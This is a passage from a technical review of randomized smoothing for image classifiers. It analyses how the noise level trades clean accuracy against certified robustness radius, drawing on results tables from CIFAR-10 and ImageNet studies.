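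If the gap were wider than 0.5, the same training noise could not fill it and would bring no benefit.

Pal and Sulam also prove an upper bound on the error that holds for regions of any shape and rises with both the training noise and the smoothing noise. The rising bound alone doesn't mean that training noise raises the error, because the actual error can be far below the bound. They show that the bound is tight only for special cases such as the separated balls.

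Their formula for the noise-trained classifier wrongly averages the label probabilities over the noise as if all the clean inputs that could have produced a noisy one were equally common. The correct average gives more weight to the more common inputs. In the 80/20 Gaussian example, their formula would leave the boundary at −0.17 at every noise level, although the best boundary for noisy inputs at σ = 1.0 is at −0.87. The interval example still holds after the correction, because its data are spread evenly and class B's region beyond the ends contains no data. The theorem on separated balls also needs the data to be spread evenly around the balls.

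They first test the theory on synthetic data. They place discs of radius 10 at random in a square with sides of 100, at least a set minimum distance apart, and compute the smoothed classifier's error for many combinations of training and smoothing noise. Training noise never helps when the minimum distance is 3, but at smaller distances it begins to help once the smoothing noise is large enough.

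Pal and Sulam then train networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at closely spaced noise levels between 0 and 1 and smooth each one at several levels. Some training noise always helps, and the best amount generally differs from the smoothing noise. They take this as a sign that natural images have a small interference distance, but they do not measure that distance, which they say nobody knows how to do efficiently.

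A simpler explanation fits the image results equally well. When a network is trained only on clean images, the noisy copies it must label are unlike anything in its training data. Pal and Sulam exclude this problem from their theory by assuming that clean training gives the right label everywhere in the domain. The benefit of training with noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may therefore have little to do with the distance between regions of the same class.

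### Labellings that noise makes impossible

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that noise also lowers accuracy by reducing the set of functions a classifier can learn. They model noise training as a vote in which each training point supports its own label at every location x, with a weight equal to the noise density at its distance from x. This is a reasonable idealisation because a network with unlimited capacity, trained on endless noisy copies of a fixed training set, would converge to this vote.

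Below a certain noise level, the vote can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training points, but above it some assignments become impossible. That noise level is the largest σ at which every training point's own vote weighs at least as much as the votes of all the other points together. The proof gives one point a different label from all the others. Once the other points' combined weight exceeds its own, they outvote it and the classifier misclassifies it.

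One illustration has nine points in a plane, one negative and eight positive, with noise drawn uniformly from a disc. When the disc's radius is 1/8, no point influences any other, so all nine keep their labels. Increasing the radius to 1/2 brings a positive neighbour within range of the negative point, which then loses its label.

This can explain the losses on a real dataset only if the threshold lies within the range of σ that people use and the true labels are among those that become impossible. Some arithmetic for CIFAR-10 suggests that the threshold is irrelevant to most images. If the other images in the 50,000-image training set were all equally far from a given image, their combined weight under Gaussian noise could exceed its own only if that distance were less than about 4.65σ, which is 1.2 at σ = 0.25 and 4.7 at σ = 1.0. Gao and colleagues list a standard deviation of about 0.2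 for the pixel values, which puts two random images roughly 16 apart. At σ = 1.0, an image at that distance has a weight of e⁻¹²³ relative to the given image's own. Only unusually close images could outweigh the given image, and this would matter only if their labels differed from its own.

The theorem therefore probably explains little of the accuracy that networks lose on CIFAR-10 between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0. It concerns the labels of training images, while clean accuracy is measured on test images. A classifier that memorised the 50,000 training images could reproduce nearly all of their labels under this much noise and still do badly on the test set.

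Gao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't test it closely. They smoothed networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, using 10,000 noisy copies per image. As the noise level rose, accuracy on clean test images fell and came closer to accuracy on the training images. They also trained networks on MNIST with random labels, which is closer to the theorem's setting because a network can fit such labels only by memorising them. More noise again narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, but accuracy fell considerably. However, a network of limited size that has to fit ever noisier images would probably show the same narrowing even below the theorem's threshold.

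### Image resolution and the scale of σ

The same σ can be a lot of noise for one set of images and very little for another. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise before it loses the content that identifies its class.

A classifier for 112 × 112 pixel images can also classify 224 × 224 images if each 2 × 2 block is first averaged into a single pixel. The average of four independent noise values has half the standard deviation of each one, so noise of 2σ on the large image becomes noise of σ on the small one. The predictions and vote shares are the same as for the small image with noise σ, but the radius formula multiplies Φ⁻¹(p_A) by 2σ instead of σ. Doubling the side length therefore allows twice the noise and twice the certified radius for the same predictions.

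The doubled radius does not cover larger visible changes, because the ℓ2 norm of the same visible change also doubles. Suppose a perturbation of norm 0.5 brightens part of the small image. The same brightening on the large image changes four times as many pixels by the same amount each, so its norm is √4 × 0.5 = 1.0.

Values of σ from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has seven times the side length of a CIFAR-10 picture, so averaging it down to 32 × 32 would reduce noise of σ = 1.0 to about 0.14, little more than the lowest level of 0.12 that Cohen and colleagues use on CIFAR-10. This conversion is only a rough guide, because some of ImageNet's thousand classes differ in details that would be lost at 32 × 32. The scale of the pixel values also matters, and many image pipelines change it by dividing the values by their standard deviation.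 If the standard deviation is 0.2, noise of σ = 0.25 added after that step equals noise of 0.05 on the original scale.

Datasets also differ in how far apart their classes are. In the two-Gaussian example, if the distance between the classes and the spread within them both doubled, the error rates would be the same at twice the σ. A noise level that hardly affects one dataset can therefore remove most of the class information from another, even if their images have the same size and pixel scale.

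## What experiments show when the noise level is varied

Proofs about decision regions explain how noise can reduce accuracy, but not by how much on real images. To measure this, experiments usually train one network for each noise level σ, smooth it with the same σ, and compare the certified accuracy curves. Most papers test only three values of σ because, as Carlini and colleagues note, each one takes a lot of computation.

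### The 2019 results

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at each of four noise levels and certified the full test set using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and the column for radius 0 is clean accuracy.

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
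| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Clean accuracy falls by 6, 11 and 19 points as σ roughly doubles each time, so each doubling lowers it by more than the last. The images that remain correctly classified have larger certified radii. The share of correctly classified images with a certified radius of at least 0.5 is 55 percent at σ = 0.25, 65 percent at σ = 0.5 and 72 percent at σ = 1.0. But the σ = 1.0 classifier gets so many fewer images right that it certifies only 34 percent of the whole test set at that radius, compared with 42 percent at σ = 0.25 and 43 percent at σ = 0.5.

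The certified accuracy curves for neighboring noise levels cross at a radius of roughly twice the smaller σ. By linear interpolation, σ = 0.25 overtakes σ = 0.12 near radius 0.21, and σ = 0.5 overtakes σ = 0.25 near 0.46. The curves for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 meet at radius 1.0. Certifying an image at that radius requires a vote share of 97.7 percent at σ = 0.5 but only 84.1 percent at σ = 1.0, and 22 percent of the test images reach the required share in each case.

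For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network of the same family, and certified 500 test images:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

On ImageNet, the smaller noise level stays ahead up to a larger radius than on CIFAR-10. At radius 1.5, certified accuracy is 29 percent with σ = 0.5 and 26 percent with σ = 1.0. The σ = 0.5 curve then drops to zero at 1.91, the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level. On CIFAR-10, the σ = 0.5 curve has already fallen to 8 percent at radius 1.5, so this limit cuts off much less. The exact crossing points on ImageNet are uncertain because only 500 images were tested. At that sample size, a certified accuracy near 40 percent has a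 standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

The error in the paper's summary table, which attributes the 19 percent at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, also affects the clean accuracy listed beside it. The σ = 1.00 classifier that achieved the result has a clean accuracy of 44 percent, not the 57 percent in the table, and Carlini and colleagues list 44 in their own comparison. Clean accuracy therefore falls by 13 points between the best classifier at radius 1.0 and the best one at radius 2.0, although the table shows no change.

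### A wider sweep on CIFAR-10

Mohapatra and colleagues extended the range to σ = 3.0, again using the same σ for training and smoothing. They report the ACR, which counts errors as radius 0, and the mean certified radius over only the correctly classified images. Dividing the first by the second gives the clean accuracy, which the table includes as a calculated column. The last two columns show the accuracy on the worst and the best of the ten classes.

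| σ | ACR | Mean radius, correct images only | Clean accuracy (calculated) | Worst class | Best class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
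| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The calculated accuracies for the first four noise levels are within about two points of the 2019 figures, which is reassuring.

The average certified radius (ACR) is highest at σ = 0.5, where it is 0.51 (standard deviation 0.03), but it is 0.50 (standard deviation 0.01) at σ = 1.0, so the true peak could be anywhere between these two noise levels. Above σ = 1.0, the ACR declines only because accuracy falls, since the mean radius of correctly classified images keeps rising.

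The rise in mean radius from 0.34 to 1.80 overstates the improvement. At σ = 3.0 the mean covers only the 18 percent of images that the classifier still gets right, and these are presumably the easiest ones. The mean also rises much more slowly than σ. It is 2.8σ at σ = 0.12, 1.6σ at σ = 0.5 and only 0.6σ at σ = 3.0. Tripling σ from 1.0 to 3.0 increases the mean by only 68 percent, even though the images it covers are presumably easier.

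### Which classes lose the accuracy

Accuracy differs greatly between classes, which the overall figure does not show. Without smoothing, the CIFAR-10 network that Mohapatra and colleagues took from the 2019 experiments has class accuracies between 78 and 96 percent. Smoothing widens this 18-point gap to 26 points at σ = 0.12 and 52 points at σ = 1.0. "Cat" is the worst class at both noise levels, while the best class changes from "automobile" to "ship".

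As the noise increases further, the gap between the best and worst classes narrows, to 40 percentage points at σ = 3.0, because the best class loses accuracy too. But the ratio of their accuracies keeps growing, from 1.4 at σ = 0.12 to 3.5 at σ = 1.0 and about 34 at σ = 3.0. From σ = 1.5 upwards, the classifier is less accurate on its worst class than random guessing would be.

To find out whether training with noise causes the imbalance, Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed networks trained without it, and the results were far worse. At σ = 0.5, one CIFAR-10 class had an accuracy of 98 percent and more than three quarters of the classes had zero, because the smoothed classifier gave almost every image the same label. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the median class fell from 78 percent without noise to 52 percent at σ = 0.12, 10 percent at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5. The imbalance can therefore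 occur without noise in training. But noisy images were unfamiliar inputs for these networks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the decision regions shrank or the networks just failed on such inputs.

A third experiment varied how many noisy copies of each training image the network receives at a time. The standard method uses one. Each cell gives the range from the worst class to the best, in percent.

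| Noisy copies | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67 to 94 | 55 to 90 | 46 to 84 | 22 to 73 |
| 10 | 76 to 96 | 68 to 92 | 51 to 84 | 28 to 74 |
| 25 | 78 to 96 | 65 to 93 | 52 to 81 | 27 to 72 |
| 50 | 68 to 97 | 48 to 84 | 0 to 87 | 3 to 64 |

Training with ten noisy copies raises accuracy on the worst class by 5 to 13 points and hardly changes it on the best, so part of the imbalance came from the training procedure. At σ = 1.0, a gap of 46 points between the best and worst classes remains. Between 25 and 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class at σ = 0.5 drops from 52 percent to zero while the best class improves. This looks more like a failed training run than a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise training, which is how Mohapatra and colleagues interpret the collapse.

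### Diffusion-based denoised smoothing

Both the classifiers and the treatment of noise have changed since 2019. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports results for denoised smoothing with a diffusion model at fixed noise levels, as a baseline for input-dependent noise. For CIFAR-10, this baseline combines two off-the-shelf models, a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with 87 million. The table compares the results with those of 2019.

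| σ | Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 77 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Diffusion-denoised | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 66 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.50 | Diffusion-denoised | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| 1.00 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 47 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
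| 1.00 | Diffusion-denoised | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 10.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the newer method improves clean accuracy over the 2019 results by almost 10 points at σ = 0.25, by 7.5 at σ = 0.5 and by only one at σ = 1.0, where its certified accuracy is lower at every radius from 0.5 upwards. The tradeoff has therefore become steeper. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 30 points in 2019 and lowers it by almost 39 with the newer method.

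The crossing points have also moved to larger radii. The curves for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 now cross near radius 0.68 instead of 0.46. In 2019, σ = 1.0 had caught up with σ = 0.5 at radius 1.0, but now σ = 0.5 still has slightly higher certified accuracy at radius 1.5.

On ImageNet the improvement is large at both noise levels tested. The denoiser there has 552 million parameters, and the classifier, a transformer called BEiT, has 305 million.

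| σ | Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Diffusion-denoised | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| 1.00 | Diffusion-denoised | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The 12-point gain in clean accuracy at σ = 1.0 fits the earlier point about resolution, since a larger image gives the denoiser more information at the same σ.

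Carlini and colleagues had already measured the same models in 2022. They also tested σ = 0.25 on ImageNet and found a clean accuracy of 82.8 percent and a certified accuracy of 71.1 percent at radius 0.5. BEiT has an accuracy of 88.6 percent without noise or smoothing, so this noise level lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points. The drop is 11.5 points at σ = 0.5 and 28.6 points at σ = 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the transformer starts from 97.9 percent and loses about 10, 21 and 48 points at the same three noise levels.

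### How far the comparison with 2019 holds

The two sets of results differ in more than the denoiser. The 2019 networks were trained only on the benchmark's training images, with noise added. The CIFAR-10 transformer is a much more recent design and was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. The 2019 results used 100,000 noisy copies per image, while *Dual Randomized Smoothing* used 10,000.

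The sample count matters most near the radius ceiling. To certify radius 0.75 at σ = 0.25, the true vote share has to be at least 99.87 percent. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY can confirm this if up to about 100 (0.1 percent) get a different label. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3 (0.03 percent). That probably explains much of why Carlini and colleagues certified 45.3 percent at this radius with 100,000 copies, compared with 35.3 percent in the table. With the larger sample, σ = 0.25 is still ahead of σ = 0.5 at radius 0.75, by 45.3 percent to 41.8, so the crossing point also depends on the sample count.

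Clean accuracy is much less sensitive to the number of copies. The observed vote share has to exceed about 51.5 percent with 10,000 copies and 50.5 percent with 100,000, and few images fall between the two. Carlini and colleagues still report 88.1, 77.0 and 49.5 percent for the three noise levels, which is 1.5 to 3.5 points higher than the later measurement. The gap at σ = 0.5 seems too large for the sample count alone to explain, so the two groups may also have run the models differently. With either set of figures, the gain over 2019 is around 10 points at low noise and no more than 2.5 at σ = 1.0.

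The smaller sample also does not explain why the newer method falls behind at σ = 1.0. At radius 1.0, the smaller sample lowers the certified radius of a borderline image by about 0.03. This reduces certified accuracy by less than one point, but the newer method trails by 2.7 points.

The extra training data matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with 36 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With the same denoiser, its clean accuracy was 83.8 percent at σ = 0.25, 65.8 percent at σ = 0.5 and 33.2 percent at σ = 1.0. This is 7 points better than the 2019 networks at the lowest noise level, no better at the middle one and 14 points worse at the highest. At low noise the denoiser helps even without extra data, but at σ = 1.0 an ordinary classifier that has never seen denoised images is less accurate than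 one trained directly on noise.

Carlini and colleagues reversed this with a small amount of further training. They fine-tuned the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 training images that had been noised and then denoised. Its clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 rose from 65.8 to 74.5 percent. At σ = 1.0, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 13.6 to 29.9 percent, well above the 2019 result of 22 percent. The near-zero gain at σ = 1.0 therefore applies to off-the-shelf classifiers and is little evidence of what denoised smoothing can do at that noise level.

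### Why denoising helps less at high noise

Carlini and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model given a very noisy image tends to invent content. It may fill in details from another class, and the classifier then labels the invented object. Their example images show this clearly for the full multi-step process. But the certified results come from a single denoising pass, and they describe its output as mostly faithful to the original and blurry. Blur may be the bigger problem for an off-the-shelf classifier, which is trained mostly on sharp images.

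In another experiment that supports this reading, they replaced the single pass with a deterministic sampler that refines the image over 18 steps without adding fresh noise. The table shows the percentage of denoised images that two off-the-shelf CIFAR-10 classifiers label correctly. These accuracies are not certified.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
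| Wide-ResNet | Single pass | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | 18 steps | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer | Single pass | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| Vision transformer | 18 steps | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

At σ = 1.0, the better sampler raises the Wide-ResNet's accuracy by 18 points and the transformer's by 3. With this sampler, the two classifiers are almost equally accurate at every noise level, although the transformer is larger and was trained on far more data. The Wide-ResNet's extra losses at high noise therefore came mainly from its difficulty classifying images denoised in a single pass. Both classifiers still fall from about 86 percent accuracy to 54 as the noise increases. A stronger classifier alone would probably not recover much of this loss, because the denoised images no longer show the right class clearly enough. A better denoiser might recover more, but it could not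 restore information lost to the noise.

The sampler is slow because it runs the diffusion model 35 times for every noisy copy. Even with a single run per copy, 100,000 copies take about two minutes per CIFAR-10 image at the speed Carlini and colleagues report.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests multi-step denoising methods that add new randomness at each step, using the same denoiser and classifier on ImageNet. It finds that the additional steps increase the variance of the output and systematically lower accuracy on clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* traces part of the loss of accuracy to the diffusion model's errors in estimating the added noise, which make the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Keeping the denoiser and training the classifier to withstand these errors improves certified accuracy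 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

At large radii, methods that train the classifier for smoothing were still ahead in 2022. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the off-the-shelf models certify 13.1 percent of ImageNet images at radius 3.0, while the ensemble method DRT certifies 23.4 percent, though its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. Such training can also enlarge the certified radii without lowering clean accuracy. In the same comparison, MACER, the training method of Zhai and colleagues, has the same 66 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the 2019 classifier with σ = 0.5, but it certifies 38 percent of images at radius 1.0, compared with 22 percent for the 2019 classifier.

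## Why base classifiers become underconfident at high noise

Two smoothed classifiers can have the same clean accuracy but very different certified radii, as MACER and the 2019 network do, because the correct class wins by different majorities. At high noise that majority is often small, even on images the smoothed classifier labels correctly. The base classifier is underconfident in this sense, though "confidence" has another meaning in machine learning.

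### Vote share and softmax score

A neural network classifier gives every class a score, usually through a softmax function, so the scores are positive and sum to 1. Many papers call the highest score on a single image the network's confidence. The vote share p_A does not depend on how high the winning score is on each noisy copy, because CERTIFY counts a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 as one vote each.

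Suppose two networks classify noisy copies of a cat photograph as either "cat" or "dog". The first gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on every copy. Its vote share is 1, so its certified radius is 3.81σ, the maximum possible with 100,000 copies. The second gives "cat" a score of 0.99 on 60 percent of the copies and 0.01 on the rest. Its vote share is 0.60 and its radius is only about 0.25σ, although its scores on single copies are more extreme.

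### Why noise training spreads out the scores

Gaussian training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct label. For example, a noisy image may have a 0.6 probability of having come from a cat, 0.3 from a dog and 0.1 from a fox. If the network's scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its expected loss is 0.90. If it scores "cat" at 0.98 and the other two at 0.01 each, its expected loss is 1.85. The expected loss is always lowest when the scores equal the probability of each class given the noisy image.

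As the noise level σ grows, more classes could have produced the same noisy image, so the probabilities of the classes given that image move closer together. Even a perfectly trained network would then assign a lower probability to its top class, and its uncertainty would be justified.

The table gives exact numbers for an input at 1 in the earlier example of two equally common Gaussian classes, centred on 1 and −1. The score is an ideal network's output for a noisy copy that lands at 1.

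| σ | Ideal score for the correct class | Vote share | Exact radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.99997 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.616 | 0.691 | 1.00 |

As noise increases, both the classifier's scores and the vote share of the top class fall, but the certified radius stays the same because the decision boundary is flat. Lower scores alone do not change a vote. The vote share falls when the highest-scoring class differs between noisy copies of the same input.

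### Converting radii into vote shares

Dividing a certified radius by σ gives Φ⁻¹(p_A), and applying Φ to the result gives the vote share, p_A. The table shows these calculations for the mean radius of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images in the sweep by Mohapatra and colleagues. The values in the last two columns are calculated from averages, not measured directly.

| σ | Mean radius, correct images | Radius divided by σ | Equivalent vote share |
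| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 2.8 | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

Converting a mean radius to a vote share overestimates the mean vote share, because Φ flattens out as its argument grows. Interpolating the 2019 certified accuracy curves gives better estimates of the mean vote share for correctly classified images, which is about 0.92 at σ = 0.25, 0.87 at σ = 0.5 and 0.80 at σ = 1.0.

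The decline would probably be steeper for a fixed set of images than in either set of figures, because the ceiling limits many radii at low noise and the harder images drop out of the average at high noise.

A low vote share at high noise is still no sign of failure in itself, since the mean radius rises throughout the sweep.

### Justified uncertainty and avoidable errors

A network can lose votes because the noise has removed information or because the network uses the remaining information poorly. In the second case, the network may be too small, its training may have stopped too early or reached a poor solution, or its training noise may not match the smoothing noise. Certified radii alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

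The clearest way to show that a network's errors are avoidable is to find another network that labels more noisy test copies correctly at the same σ. On CIFAR-10, diffusion-based methods have clean accuracy about 10 points higher than the 2019 networks at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, so the noise had not removed all the information that the 2019 networks failed to use. Part of the gain came from extra training data, so limited data is also an avoidable cause of error. Failing to find a better classifier would be much weaker evidence that the errors are unavoidable, since every network tried might share the same weakness.

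Other tests can point to the cause. Low accuracy on noisy copies of the training images suggests that a larger network or longer training would help. Varying the training noise while keeping the smoothing noise fixed would reveal a mismatch between the two. On synthetic data, where the true class probabilities are known, one can directly compare them with the network's scores.

Another check is whether the network is calibrated on noisy test copies. When the top class scores 0.6, it should be correct 60 percent of the time. If it is correct 75 percent of the time, the scores are too low, and the network is underconfident in the usual statistical sense. But a well-calibrated network can still fail to use all the available information. For example, with ten equally common classes, a network that ignores the image and scores every class at 0.1 is perfectly calibrated.

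### When the lost votes spread over many classes

The short formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) loses more radius as the losing votes spread over more classes. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss on a subset of ImageNet images, using the denoising pipeline of Carlini and colleagues. It measures spread by the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, which is 0 when all thousand classes are equally likely and 0.999 when one class has all the probability. The last column, calculated from the paper's radii, gives the share of the radius that the short formula loses.

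| σ | Distance from uniform | Radius, two-probability formula | Radius, short formula | Radius lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 5.89 | 5.89 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.996 | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 0.989 | 3.68 | 3.21 | 13% |
| 0.40 | 0.986 | 2.49 | 1.97 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0.976 | 1.28 | 0.59 | 54% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 100% |

The class probabilities move towards uniform as σ grows but stay far from it. A distribution spread evenly over just 50 of the thousand classes would have a distance of 0.95 from uniform. The absolute gap between the two radii shrinks again at σ = 0.60 because little radius is left, but the proportion lost keeps rising.

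The table is good evidence for the direction of the effect but poor evidence for its usual size. With the 10,000 samples used here, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 is 0.80, so 5.89 cannot be a certified radius on the usual pixel scale, and the paper does not explain its units. The subset also cannot be typical of ImageNet, because the short formula certifies nothing on it at σ = 0.60, while the 2019 network certified 38 percent of its test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 1.0.

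Delattre and colleagues propose a different certification procedure, LVM-RS, which needs no retraining. It averages scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes, and the radius formula holds for these averages too. Scores can vary much less than votes. If a class scores 0.45 on half of the copies and 0.55 on the other half, its score has a variance of 0.0025, while its votes have a variance of 0.25 in a two-class problem. LVM-RS uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a tighter confidence bound when the observed variance is small. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the margin of error in this example is about 0.021 for votes and 0.004 for scores.

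Using scores instead of votes can also reduce the winner's lead. For the network that scored "cat" at 0.55 on every copy, the radius would fall from the ceiling to about 0.13σ. LVM-RS therefore chooses for each input among votes, softmax scores and sparsemax, which sets low scores to zero. It also chooses among 50 settings of a temperature that makes the scores more or less extreme. It makes these choices on a first batch of noisy copies and computes the radius from a second.

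The gains on CIFAR-10 grow with the noise level. These are certified accuracies at radius 0.5, in percent, with 100,000 copies per image:

| σ | Vote counting | LVM-RS | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 58.3 | 60.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 50.4 | 55.5 | 5.1 |
| 1.00 | 33.1 | 43.2 | 10.1 |

On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, the gain at the same radius is 0.3 points at σ = 0.25 and 6.5 points at σ = 1.0. The classifier's weights are the same in both columns, so a low vote share does not necessarily mean that the network's outputs contain too little information to certify a larger radius.

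Choosing the conversion separately for each input is a serious problem because each choice defines a different smoothed classifier, and the certificate covers only the one chosen for the original image. If an attacker changes the image, LVM-RS may use another conversion, and the certificate does not cover the resulting prediction. Fixing one conversion in advance for all inputs would avoid this, but the gains might be smaller.

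### Overconfidence at nearby inputs

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) start from what looks like the opposite problem, that smoothed classifiers are overconfident. They trained a network at σ = 0.5 and searched around CIFAR-10 test images for perturbations that move the smoothed classifier's prediction away from the correct class. The table gives the average vote shares in percent.

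| Search distance | Correct class | Strongest wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean image) | 66.4 | 24.2 |
| 2.0 | 24.3 | 59.5 |
| 3.0 | 14.2 | 71.8 |
| 4.0 | 11.3 | 78.5 |
| 5.0 | 10.7 | 82.0 |

They argue that nearby inputs confidently assigned to a wrong class limit the original image's certified radius. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, so their radii can add up to no more than the distance between their centers. If an input at distance 2.0 from the original image has a wrong-class vote share of 0.99 at σ = 0.5, its certified radius is 1.16, and the original image's radius can be at most 0.84.

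The averages in the table do not show one image's radius limiting another's. A vote share of 82 percent gives a radius of only 0.46, so an image 5.0 away can still have a radius of about 4.5. At distance 2.0, the average share allows a radius of about 1.9, roughly the maximum at this noise level. Individual images may still be affected.

The 82 percent figure is not clearly excessive either. The 66.4 percent for clean images is an average for the correct class, including images on which another class wins. A fairer comparison is the winning class's share, whether or not that class is correct. If the network is the paper's Gaussian-trained baseline, that share is roughly 72 to 81 percent, based on its certified accuracy curve. Jeong and colleagues also note that some of the perturbed images look like members of another class, and a high vote share for the new class is reasonable for those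 images.

Their training method tries to reduce the overconfidence in three steps:

1. Starting from a training image, take several gradient steps that lower the correct class's average score over a few noisy copies. There is no separate cap on how far the result may lie from the original.
2. Pick a random point between the original image and the result, no more than halfway along.
3. Train the network to give noisy copies of that point a blend of the original image's scores and equal scores for all classes, with more weight on equal scores the further away the point is.

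An optional variant also replaces the original image in the ordinary loss with the result of the first gradient step. The paper describes the effect as better calibration, but it does not test whether scores or vote shares match the frequency of correct answers. Its evidence is that training changes where the prediction switches between a clean image and an adversarial one.

The overconfidence claim is compatible with underconfidence at high noise, because the same network can be overconfident in wrong classes at perturbed inputs and underconfident in the correct class at clean inputs. The paper does not compare off-class vote shares across noise levels, so it does not show whether overconfidence grows or shrinks with σ.

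### Confidence-aware training

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) gives two possible reasons for a low vote share on a training image. The network may not yet have been trained on enough noisy copies of the image, or some of the copies may be too hard to classify. In the second case, forcing the network to label them correctly could make it memorise noise and do worse on new images. The paper's method, CAT-RS, estimates the vote share of each training image from four noisy copies and adjusts the training loss accordingly.

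Suppose the network labels three of the four copies correctly. The method draws a number K from a binomial distribution with four trials and a success probability of 3/4, then trains only on the K copies with the lowest losses. On average, this leaves out one copy, the one with the highest loss. The method always keeps at least one copy so that an image the network has not learned yet stays in training. An estimate from four copies is crude, and the method does not establish which of the two explanations is true for a given image.

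When K is 4, the method adds a second loss. It slightly alters the noise in each copy to push the network's scores as far as possible from a set of target scores, then trains on the worst case. The target scores come from another network, trained beforehand at σ = 0.25. This step is for images with vote shares close to 1, because ordinary training rarely includes the few noisy copies of them that the network would get wrong.

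### Results at three noise levels

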